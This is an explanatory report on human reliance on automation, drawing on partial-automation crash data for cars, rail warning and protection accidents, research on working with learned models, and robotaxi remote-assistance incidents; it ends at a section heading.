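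By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85 per cent of the total. Among the 19 other manufacturers in the NTSB's count, the most reported by any one was 99, and 17, including Ford, had reported 35 or fewer. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers other than Tesla had the equipment for partial automation. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

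Much of the gap comes from how companies learn of crashes. Tesla listed data sent by the car as the source of 83 per cent of its reports. The other 17 per cent were about 415 crashes, four times as many as the next manufacturer reported from all sources, so detection may not explain the whole gap. Tesla may have more cars with the system in use, or its drivers may use it more. The reports do not include miles driven with the automation on, so they cannot show whether one system crashes more often than another.

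A report also does not mean that the automation caused the crash. The Katy crash would be reportable if Full Self-Driving was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the car hit the house, even though the driver was pressing the accelerator.

Even when a manufacturer reports a crash, the details may be missing, because US rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on. In San Antonio, the main BlueCruise computer saved nothing about the crash, and investigators could not determine why. In Philadelphia, the computer saved only the last two seconds before impact, too little to show when the other car had swerved out of the way. Without Ford's help in reading the data, neither the police nor the NTSB could have known that BlueCruise was on. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. NHTSA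 had planned to consider similar requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

NHTSA's investigations of particular systems can fill some of the gaps. The agency is examining Ford's BlueCruise, and drivers have sent in more than 2,000 reports about it. According to Jacobs, Ford told the agency that roughly three dozen of these reports involved crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. In March 2026, NHTSA also stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. Condon reports that this investigation could lead to a recall, and that a separate one covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving.

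## Train drivers, automatic protection and automatic driving

A fast train may need a kilometre or more to stop, so its driver often can't see a hazard in time, as a car driver usually can. Train drivers have to act on information about track they can't see yet, which they get from signals, the speed limits in a timetable book or the figures on a screen in the cab. They also learn each route, so they know where to start braking.

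Railways use three kinds of automation to support or replace the driver. A warning system makes a sound in the cab and, if the driver acknowledges it, leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic protection compares the train's speed with the limit and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a red signal. Automatic operation accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at platforms, while a protection system sets the maximum speed.

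The rail industry grades automation from 0 to 4.

| Grade | What the automation does | What people on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides no automatic protection | The driver does all the driving. |
| 1 | Brakes if the train breaks a limit it supervises | The driver accelerates, brakes, works the doors and watches the line. |
| 2 | Also drives the train between stations | The driver stays in the cab, starts the train, watches the line and takes over if something fails. |
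| 3 | Also starts the train and runs it without a driver in the cab | An attendant handles emergencies and may work the doors. |
| 4 | Runs the whole service | Nobody needs to be on board. Staff supervise from a control centre. |

The driver's job changes most between grades 1 and 2, from driving to supervising, much as it does for someone using partial automation in a car. But drivers at the lower grades also depend on machines for information.

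### One horn with several meanings

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) uses magnets between the rails. As a train approaches a green signal, a bell or chime sounds in the cab. For a red or yellow signal, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button. Pressing it silences the horn and leaves the driver in control. It also changes a display on the desk, nicknamed the sunflower, to remind the driver of the warning.

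Railway engineers later used the same horn, button and sunflower for many speed restrictions and some level crossings. When the horn sounds, the driver may therefore need to prepare to stop, slow down a little or, if the train is already slow enough, do nothing. In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills studied whether these extra uses made drivers less reliable at responding to signals.

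In one of their 20 scenarios, a driver passes a yellow signal, which is unusual at that place, and cancels the horn. The horn then sounds again for a permanent speed restriction. The driver is used to ignoring this second warning because trains there never go fast enough for the restriction to matter. The next signal is red. The sunflower now refers to both warnings, and a driver who connects it only with the speed restriction may not brake in time. McLeod and colleagues call this a mode error, because the horn has two meanings and the driver acts on the wrong one.

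They also surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 (56 per cent) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most had done so between one and six times, and about 2 per cent did it daily. More than three quarters had come across a magnet they were not expecting, and 16 per cent had been confused about what a warning meant.

Data recorded in the cab provide more direct evidence, though from a very small sample. In seven of the 11 cases, the driver was already pressing the button when the horn sounded. In the other four, drivers responded in 0.6 seconds on average. These fast responses suggest a practised habit, but the early presses also suggest that drivers had seen the magnet ahead and were probably looking at the track. A quick press does no harm if the driver then works out what the warning was for. Drivers accelerated after five of the 11 warnings, which the researchers considered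 mostly appropriate.

Between 1996 and 2002, the most common reason for a British train to pass a red signal was that the driver had not responded to an earlier caution signal. These drivers correctly cancelled the warning horn but did not brake as they should have. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, cites crashes at Purley in 1989 and Watford Junction in 1996 in which the driver had cancelled two warnings before reaching the red signal.

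Their explanation is that drivers interpret a horn using what they know of the route, what has just happened and what they expect next. If the last six caution signals changed to green before the train reached them, a driver may expect the seventh to do the same. Such expectations are usually right, and driving a train would be very difficult without them. This makes it hard to blame a particular error on habit. Ten years after the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash, Stanton and Walker still considered it an open question why the driver had passed a red signal. The use of AWS was one of five aspects they examined.

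AWS can also regain a driver's attention. When Merat and others recorded train drivers' eye movements, they found that for a significant proportion of signals the driver was looking elsewhere until the sound drew their attention. This contradicts witnesses at the inquiry into another crash, at Southall, who said that drivers would always be looking at a signal before the horn sounded.

The surveyed drivers thought the network would be less safe if AWS applied only to signals, but the researchers concluded that its extra uses had made drivers less reliable. Both could be right, since sounding the horn for speed restrictions may make drivers more likely to slow down for them but make the same horn less informative at signals. The study did not measure how often drivers made errors with and without the extra uses, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

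Automatic protection is a backup for a driver who cancels a warning and does not brake. But drivers can also misunderstand the protection system. In another of the 20 scenarios, a train passes a red signal and the protection system stops it. The driver misses the light that shows why the train stopped, assumes that AWS has applied the brakes for no reason, resets the system and drives on.

### The Cambrian line: a screen that could not reveal its own failure

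On the Cambrian lines in Wales, the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) replaces trackside signals. A control centre sends each train permission to travel a certain distance, along with the speed limits. The driver sees the limit on a screen, and the train brakes automatically if it goes too fast. Temporary speed restrictions have no trackside signs, so if one is missing from the data, the screen does not show it and the automatic protection does not enforce it.

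On the night of 19 October 2017, the computer that sends this information restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Temporary restrictions did not survive a restart, so a second computer had to send them again. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the British rail accident investigators, RAIB, reports that this failed because part of the second computer's software had stopped working, probably due to a corrupted database. While restoring the service, staff overwrote the records that could have confirmed this.

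Seven speed restrictions, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming, were missing the next morning. The drivers of the first three trains over the line reported nothing. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with his display. Nobody was hurt, but a train that comes into view 250 metres from a crossing reaches it in 11 seconds at 80 km/h, compared with 30 seconds at 30 km/h.

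The signallers had no practical way to catch the fault. After each restart, they had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run. But the software that had failed to send the restrictions was also responsible for updating the screen, which still showed the data from before the restart. Every restriction appeared with a green flag, meaning it was in force, and the button for resuming the service was active.

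There were two small clues. After a normal restart, the green flags came back one by one, but this time they all reappeared together. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for this. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the training nor the manual explained the message.

On a French high-speed line with similar equipment, engineers had changed the memory so that restrictions survived a restart. The supplier considered this unnecessary on the Cambrian lines because it counted on the signallers' check of the screen to make the system safe enough. But that check was not independent, since it depended on the same software as the process it was meant to verify.

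Drivers were better placed to notice, because they received weekly notices of temporary restrictions and were supposed to report any that did not appear in the cab. The restriction that the fourth train broke had been in place since 2014. RAIB does not explain why the first three drivers reported nothing, but it warns that staff rely heavily on the displayed speed, which may override what they remember from the notices. On a line with traditional signals, a sign and an AWS warning would also have reminded drivers of the restriction.

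RAIB did not treat the three drivers' silence as a cause, because ERTMS was supposed to manage the restrictions to the highest of four safety levels without depending on drivers' memories. That is a fair way to allocate responsibility, although it was a driver who discovered the fault after the signallers' check had failed. The control centre later began using a separate data logger to check the restrictions after each restart, and maintenance staff began checking daily that trains were receiving them.

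### Washington: a stopped train that the system could not detect

Washington's Metrorail was designed in the early 1970s to run with little input from the operator. In automatic mode, which corresponds to grade 2, the system drove the train while the operator watched the console and the track. On 22 June 2009, a train in this mode ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

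The system located trains by sending an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats a section as occupied when its receiver stops detecting the signal. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) found that faulty equipment was producing a signal that imitated the real one. The system therefore treated one 225-metre section as empty when a train was in it. It had missed almost every train there for five days.

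Most trains were moving fast enough to roll through the section, but train 214 was not. Its operator was driving manually, against the rules, because he did not trust the automation to stop his train in the right place at platforms. He was going slowly because of congestion and entered the section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45 mph. Once the system stopped detecting the train, it sent no speed command, which had the same effect as a stop command. The train came to rest entirely inside the faulty section. The operator thought he was waiting for the train ahead. The NTSB points out that a train in automatic mode could also have entered slowly in congested traffic.

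Train 112, behind it, had stopped correctly. Then its speed command changed from zero to 55 mph, and it set off towards the train that the system could no longer detect. The operator had told passengers there was a train ahead, although she could not have seen it from where she was. When her train started moving again, she could reasonably have assumed that the other one had moved on.

The NTSB's tests showed that the driver would have had a partial view of the stationary train from 360 metres away and a full view from 143 metres. If she had braked the moment it came fully into view, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph. With a three-second delay, they would have collided at about 44 mph. The investigators concluded that she could not have prevented the crash once the stationary train was in full view.

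The partial view gave her a slightly better chance. If her train was doing about 55 mph, NTSB's figures imply that it needed roughly 180 metres to stop. She would then have had about seven seconds after first glimpsing the other train to begin emergency braking. By then she would have had to realise that it was on her track, that it was not moving and that the automation was not going to brake.

Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed, but could not tell when she had pressed it. The NTSB suggests that she had probably come to trust the system, and cites the 1993 experiment on how people monitor reliable software. That is a plausible account of what she expected, but it does not show that she was watching the track poorly. The people who monitored badly in that experiment were busy with other tasks, whereas she had few.

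Controllers at the operations centre had even less chance of catching the fault. Their system produced about 8,000 alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds on average, about track sections that seemed wrongly occupied or wrongly empty. The software classed these alarms as minor and cleared them after a minute if nobody responded. It also deleted a train from the display, without an alarm, if all signs of it disappeared for 30 seconds. The designers had added this feature to remove trains that did not exist, but it could also remove a real train that the track had stopped detecting.

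Maintenance staff had the best opportunity to prevent the crash. After a similar failure led to two near-collisions in 2005, Metrorail developed a better test for track sections. Technicians had worked on the faulty section a few days before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the new test would have revealed the problem, but none of the technicians it interviewed knew about the test.

After the crash, Metrorail had operators drive all its trains manually. This gave them more to do, but the protection system still relied on the track to detect trains. A faulty section of track could therefore have caused the system to permit a dangerous speed in either manual or automatic mode.

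### Santiago de Compostela: green signals before a sharp curve

On 24 July 2013, a Spanish express train derailed at 179 km/h on a curve near Santiago de Compostela where the limit was 80 km/h. The accident killed 80 people, according to the *Informe final sobre el accidente grave ferroviario nº 0054/2013* (2014) by Spain's rail accident investigation commission (CIAF). The driver had been on the phone for 100 seconds while the train travelled at almost 200 km/h.

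The call was about work. The ticket inspector wanted to help a family get off at a later station and asked whether the train would fit at a particular platform track. The driver said it would, and had to repeat his answer three times. In its 2011 advice on phones, the train operator had warned that after about a minute people become more involved in a call and stop processing information about their driving.

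The driver normally used a signal about 3.6 kilometres before the curve as his cue to brake. He passed it 43 seconds into the call. Slowing from 199 to 80 km/h over that distance would have required only gentle braking, at about 0.36 metres per second squared. When the call ended, the curve was about 400 metres away and he would have needed more than 3 metres per second squared, far more than a train's brakes can provide. If emergency braking could slow the train at 1 metre per second squared, he would have had to start braking about 16 seconds before the call ended to reach 80 km/h by the curve.

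The driver knew about the curve, and the information he needed was in his timetable book and the line's table of speed limits, but nothing in the cab reminded him of the curve. Both signals before it were green, and the sounds in the cab confirmed this. The green signals meant that the track ahead was clear, not that 200 km/h was safe in the curve.

The train had a protection system called ASFA, but it was not supervising the speed limit at this curve. It had sounded two alarms earlier in the journey when the train slightly exceeded 200 km/h. The driver also had to press a pedal regularly to show that he had not collapsed. He pressed it several times during the call, so pressing it did not show that he was thinking about the curve.

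The train also had ERTMS equipment, but the operator had stopped using it on this line because of reliability problems. Using it might not have prevented the accident, because the line's ERTMS did not cover either end of the route and the curve was close to one end.

CIAF attributed the accident to excessive speed, which it said resulted from the driver not following the timetable and speed table. It listed his inattention during the call as a contributing cause. Its recommendations included trackside signs for large speed reductions and beacons that would brake a train approaching such a reduction too fast. Within minutes of the crash, the driver had told the control centre that he had warned a safety official about the curve, and that a driver should not meet green signals before a limit of 80.

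The European Railway Agency later published a report on how CIAF had handled the investigation, and CIAF defended its independence in its *Comunicado de la Comisión de Investigación de Accidentes Ferroviarios* (2016). In July 2024 a Spanish court held the driver responsible, along with a former head of safety at Adif, the company that manages the track. Each was sentenced to 30 months in prison, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024). The court counted 79 deaths.

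### How protection compares with relying on the driver

Investigators write reports about trains that crash or nearly crash, and seldom about trains that brake automatically and arrive safely, so these cases could make automatic protection seem more dangerous than it is. The Santiago crash also supports adding more protection, since a system that enforced the speed limit at the curve would have slowed the train while the driver was talking.

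Between July 2008 and January 2013, CIAF investigated six other derailments of trains that had entered curves too fast. One train was doing 151 km/h where the limit was 90, and another was doing 77 where it was 40. All six curves had trackside speed signs, but none had ASFA beacons, because the rules did not require them. After these accidents, CIAF mainly recommended measures to discourage risky behaviour by drivers. Adif's records for its network from 2005 until the Santiago accident list 20 events caused mainly by excessive speed, including 13 at points and five at temporary restrictions.

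These figures show that drivers still miss speed limits despite signs and route knowledge. They do not show how many accidents protection prevents, because they do not count the trains that passed such places safely or compare protected lines with unprotected ones. The British records of drivers who cancelled a warning and did not brake have the same limitation, but they too describe errors that automatic braking is designed to catch.

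Another argument for protection is that it does better than an unaided driver as long as it fails less often than the driver would, even if drivers come to rely on it completely. Suppose that drivers without protection miss a speed limit 10 times in 100,000 approaches, and that a protection system fails once in 100,000. Even if drivers never noticed a failure, trains would break the limit once instead of 10 times.

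Drivers who still know the limits can reduce the risk that automatic protection leaves, but the protection may make them less likely to do so. Young, Stanton and Walker (2006) warned in *In loco intellegentia* that automatic protection was bringing train automation closer to that of aircraft, and creating the problem of keeping drivers attentive and aware of what the system was doing. This is a reason to give drivers an independent source of information, such as a trackside sign, as well as the protection system.

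A comparison of driver error with equipment faults also has to include every train that a fault affects. A distracted driver endangers one train, but the restart on the Cambrian line removed seven speed restrictions for every train until someone noticed. The faulty section in Washington failed to detect almost every train for five days. Simon French, Britain's chief inspector of rail accidents, says in RAIB's *Report 17/2019* (2019) that much of the experience with ERTMS on the Cambrian lines has been positive, but some incidents were potentially dangerous.

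## What changes when the automation is a learned model

Most of the automated systems in the accidents described so far, such as MCAS and Metrorail's protection system, followed written rules. People who work with a learned model may make new kinds of error, or they may make the same kinds as before.

### Endsley's five ironies of AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that all the problems Bainbridge described in 1983 remain with learned models, including fading skills and poor awareness of what the machine is doing. She says learned models add five more problems, which she calls ironies after Bainbridge's title.

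The first is that AI is "still not that intelligent". Endsley wrote that machine learning recognises patterns without a model of cause and effect, so it struggles with situations unlike its training data. She also described ChatGPT as capable only of rephrasing stored information and predicting the next word. That description no longer fits AI in general. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that had been open for decades, which took more than rephrasing existing work. Endsley's forecast that AI would not take over whole tasks also now looks wrong for driving. In a filing to a California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that its driverless taxis make tens of thousands of paid trips a day in the state, although the cars still request help from people.

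Endsley's professional society, HFES, has kept to the stronger view. Its *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement mainly about military AI, says the technology is not intelligent or reliable enough for complex settings where lives are at stake. It cites Endsley's paper and one from 2021 for this claim, but neither can show how systems perform in 2026. An HFES slide by Endsley, *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, makes the narrower claim that AI cannot handle many unforeseen situations. This claim is easier to defend, and it matters more to operators because a driver needs to know where the sign reader will fail, and its general intelligence is a poor guide to that.

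Endsley also argues that people understand AI less as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. Because a learned model has no written rules to consult, users have to work out from experience how it behaves. She cites research in which people formed very inaccurate ideas of how AI systems worked and held on to them despite correction. This research is good evidence that people misunderstand learned models, but weaker evidence that they understand more capable models less. A system that can read muddy road signs may be easier to predict than one that can't, because it behaves more like a person.

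The third irony is that more capable AI makes people worse at compensating for its shortcomings. People normally slow down or look around when they feel unsure, but this only works if they notice that they are unsure. Endsley's review of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness were only weakly related to how aware they actually were. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency and 21 per cent overreliance. These groups may have been mostly different drivers, and the figures record opinions, so they don't show that anyone misjudged their awareness. The finding that drivers did more unrelated tasks with later versions of one manufacturer's system is better evidence from transport, because it compares a more capable system with a less capable one.

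Fourth, Endsley argues that a model's limitations and biases become harder to see as the model improves, and that people who start from its advice tend to look for evidence that agrees with it. Her examples of hidden bias come from hiring, face recognition and social media. The pathologists who moved towards a model's estimate even when it was wrong support her second claim, but this evidence also comes from outside transport.

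The last irony is that a fluent answer can remove some of the cues people use to judge information, including its source, its age and any sign of conflict in the data. Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT, given 100 questions on topics known for misinformation, produced false accounts for 80 per cent of them. The test used an early chatbot and did not measure whether readers believed its answers. The problem is also older than chatbots, since a crisp dashboard symbol can hide how uncertain a car's sign-recognition system is.

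People may use an AI poorly even when it states its confidence. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, interviewed Alex Moehring, a management researcher who gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers were less accurate than the AI alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95 per cent sure. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. People may therefore make too little use of an AI that states its confidence, although they may also trust a fluent one too much.

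### The argument that the principles have not changed

Kaliardos (2022), a human factors specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration, objected to treating AI as a special case. He argued in *Enough Fluff* that the basic principles of how people work with automation "have not changed". Operators care about what the machine does and what it communicates to them. Someone dictating a message to a phone cares whether the words come out right and how quickly, and usually doesn't know whether the software uses AI.

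Kaliardos took four recommendations from the National Academies' report on human-AI teaming and replaced "AI" with a blank. The recommendations were that people should be able to understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. "Automation" fits every blank as well as "AI" does. He concluded that writers should say "AI" only when it makes a specific difference to the people using the system.

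Machine learning tools already support aviation workers in several areas. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teams in Aviation* likewise describes these tools as "just more automation", because the pilot or controller remains in command.

This position is closer to Endsley's than it sounds, since she also expects the old problems to carry over. The one exception Kaliardos grants is that a learned model may be unable to explain its output when an operator needs an explanation. He also assumes that the model does not change while in use. That is reasonable for a single flight, but a car may receive dozens of software updates while one driver owns it.

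His test is useful for AI too. A difference counts if it changes what the operator sees or has to do. Learned models may differ in this way in where they fail and in how updates change where they fail. They may also lead people to count the same evidence twice.

### Failures without a simple pattern

A driver who knew BlueCruise's rule about stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph would know when to watch for stopped cars. Nobody can give the driver a similar rule for a sign-reading system that misreads one muddy 50 sign and reads the next correctly.

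In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested how the pattern of an AI's errors affects the people who work with it. Online participants played a game in which an AI judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They decided when to accept its judgment, and learned from feedback which objects it got wrong. They did better when the errors followed a simple rule based on features they could see, and when the AI failed consistently on the same kind of object. How well a person can work with an AI therefore depends on the pattern of its errors as well as its accuracy.

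The researchers planned the errors in this game, so it shows how people respond to irregular failures, not how irregular the failures of real vehicles are. The difference between learned models and older automation is also a matter of degree. The Asiana pilots were using rule-based software, but the rules for when the autothrottle would hold speed were so intricate that none of the pilots applied the right one. A learned model can have weaknesses that a driver can learn, such as trouble with low sun, but there is no guarantee that these are its only weaknesses.

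### Updates that move the errors

Software updates usually aim to make a system more accurate, but they can also make what users have learned about its errors out of date. Suppose a car's sign reader makes five errors in 100 readings, all at road works, and the driver has learned to check every sign there and so catches all five. An update then cuts the errors to two in 100, but both are on clear stretches of motorway, where the driver never checks. The sign reader is more accurate, but the driver now follows two wrong readings instead of none.

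*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in another experiment with the same kind of game. Participants' results could get worse when a more accurate AI replaced the one they were used to, if the new AI made errors on objects that the old one had judged correctly. The paper measures an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the sign example, the harm comes from the two signs that the new version gets wrong out of the 95 that the old one got right, so compatibility is 93/95, or about 98 per cent.

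The same paper tested models trained on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Penalising new errors during training made updates more compatible, though developers may have to give up some accuracy.

A recall of Waymo's robotaxis shows that an update can introduce errors in vehicles too. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this, but no collisions.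 It updated all 3,067 vehicles in November.

The feature itself had not changed, so testing it alone might not have revealed the problem. The recall is evidence that an update can create new errors in a vehicle. But these cars had no drivers, so the evidence that people keep trusting the machine as they did before an update, and rely on it when they shouldn't, comes only from a game.

The fix may also have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

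### Counting the same evidence twice

A second opinion is worth less if it rests on the same evidence as the first. Suppose that a driver sees a muddy sign, knows that 50 and 80 are equally common on this road, and judges from the blurred shape that 80 is four times as likely. That is a probability of 80 per cent. The car's sign reader also favours 80 by four to one. If its evidence were independent of the driver's, Bayes' rule would multiply the two:

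4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent

But if the camera's reading is based only on the same blurred shape, it adds no information, and the probability is still 80 per cent. A driver who multiplied anyway would estimate the chance of error at 6 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

Moehring described to Krass an experiment, run with Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, that found this kind of double counting among more than 225 radiologists. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with the help of an AI trained on about a quarter of a million images. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, so most could have improved by copying it. Yet on average its assessments made no difference to their accuracy.

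The average combines gains on some X-rays with losses on others. When the AI's assessment was confident, particularly that an X-ray was clear, it made the radiologists more accurate. When it was uncertain, it made them less accurate. Moehring identifies two departures from Bayes' rule. The radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. For example, a faint shadow might lead both the radiologist and the AI to rate disease as slightly more likely, and the radiologist might then treat the AI's rating as confirmation.

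Nobody has shown that drivers or pilots do this with learned models, and the conditions differ. A radiologist can study an image and receives a probability, while a driver sees a symbol and has a second or two to respond. The error can also occur without AI. On the Cambrian line, signallers checked speed restrictions on a screen that depended on the software they were checking. But cameras make the overlap more likely, because they record the same road in the same light that the driver sees it. A radar return or a mapped speed limit would depend less on what the driver can see.

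### Where operators now meet learned models

Car drivers mostly encounter learned models through perception software, which identifies signs, lanes and other vehicles in camera images. The result reaches them as a symbol, an alert or a movement of the car, so they may not know that a model was involved.

In aviation, *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) gives the FAA guidance on using such models in tools that support air traffic control. These tools leave the controller in charge, so the laboratory research on advice is relevant, but the guidance is not evidence of how controllers perform with them. Rail provides even less evidence, because the accidents at Washington and Santiago and the failure on the Cambrian line all involved conventional equipment.

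Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within a set area and do not need anyone on board to take over. They have created a different job, in which a person in an office answers questions that the software can send when it cannot determine with confidence what to do.

### Remote staff who answer robotaxis' questions

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Nobody is therefore watching each car continuously. About half the agents are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines.

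Waymo (2024) explains that an agent can watch and rewind live video from the car's outside cameras, and can see a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. If the car meets an odd arrangement of traffic cones, for example, it may send the agent a question about whether they close a lane. Waymo's *Advice, not control* stresses that the software can use or reject the answer. The agent still has to understand the scene without having followed the journey, like a driver who looks up from a phone, although the car is often already stationary.

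One wrong answer is unusually well documented. On 12 January 2026, at about 7.55 in the morning, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

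1. The Waymo stopped, before any other vehicle had done so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo's software sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had acted correctly until a person gave it false information, a reversal of the usual case in which a person fails to catch a machine's error. The NTSB's preliminary report does not identify the images the agent saw or explain the answer. "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see them. Four human drivers had also passed the bus before the agent answered, so a poor view on a screen is not the only possible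 explanation.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the possibility that a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed to the incident. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause because Waymo's typical one-way delay to its US centres is about 0.15 seconds and the bus was standing still with its arms out. The lack of a US licence also seems unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, and the staff who need only a foreign licence work overseas.

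According to the senator's report, every company told his office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this vehicle followed it. A car can reject an instruction to drive into something its sensors detect. The safeguard is weakest when the car has asked the agent for a fact it could not determine itself, such as whether a bus is loading children, because it then has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

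Remote staff can also fail by answering too late. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo says its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above usual, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

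Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they counted as unable to proceed without help. That total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. An average of 43 cars per agent can mislead, because one unusual condition can make many cars running the same software request help at once. Waymo has since added a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they request help less often.

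Tesla also lets remote staff drive its robotaxis, at up to 10 mph. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which draws on an analysis by Electrek, lists five collisions. In Austin in July 2025, a remote operator took over a car that would not move and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barrier at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The other three collisions were with a tree stump, a parked car and a rubbish container, the last two at about 1 mph or less.

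These were errors in steering a car from a distance, so they are weak evidence of how well people answer questions. They also do not show that remote driving is more dangerous than leaving the car to its software, because operators tend to take over when a car is already stuck in a tight space. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of times operators took over without hitting anything, which Tesla does not publish.

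All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff step in. One of them, the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), records every session and investigates its specialists' errors, so at least some of the evidence exists. Its specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and it has a programme to manage fatigue. When the senator asked for any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, Aurora replied that its specialists only give advice and do not operate the truck, although the agent in Austin was also only giving advice.

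## Displays, explanations and procedures that help people catch errors

The remote agent in Austin had to judge from a screen whether a school bus was loading children, and gave the wrong answer. Designers can try to prevent such errors by changing what operators see or when they see it. For example, a car might display which vehicles it has detected, or a decision aid might show its advice only after the operator has made a judgement.

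### Showing what the machine detects and intends

A transparent system displays, while it is working, what it has detected, what it is about to do and what it cannot handle. This is meant to help operators avoid misreading the system's state or missing a problem it has not reported. According to slides from the National Academies, operators need to understand what information the system has about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and the limits of its performance.

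Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, distinguishes transparency from explanation. Transparency concerns the present and near future, and supports situation awareness. Explanations mostly cover what the system did, and help people build a mental model of it. Her example of designing for transparency is automated driving in a Tesla. Suppose such a car slows sharply because its software has misclassified a shadow as an obstacle. An explanation afterwards might help the driver on the next trip. A transparent display would mark the supposed obstacle before the car slowed, so the driver could look at the road, see nothing there and press the accelerator.

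Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays of this kind with 48 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through a town and six times failed, without an alarm, to deal with a hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Some drivers saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, projected onto their view of the road. Others saw a green line along the car's planned path, both boxes and line, or neither. When the car failed, the hazard had no box around it or the line ran through it.

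Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those with no display. Adding the line to the boxes lowered the ratings, perhaps because it cluttered the view. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time, which they did in about 85 per cent of events.

Wang and colleagues calculate that the displays helped indirectly, because they raised drivers' awareness and more aware drivers took over more successfully. However, drivers rated their own awareness after each event, so those who had just avoided a pedestrian may have given higher ratings for that reason. With only 12 drivers for each display, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit. The paper's discussion describes drivers as more aware at night, but its results show lower awareness and fewer successful takeovers at night.

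Showing the planned path increased trust by about 16 points, and showing the path and boxes together increased it by about 21, on a scale where drivers' scores ranged from 0 to 91. The added trust is a doubtful benefit, since the car had failed in every test event. A missing box is also a weak signal, because the driver has to look at the pedestrian to notice that the box isn't there. People miss problems for the same reason when an alarm stays silent.

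### Whether extra information exposes wrong advice

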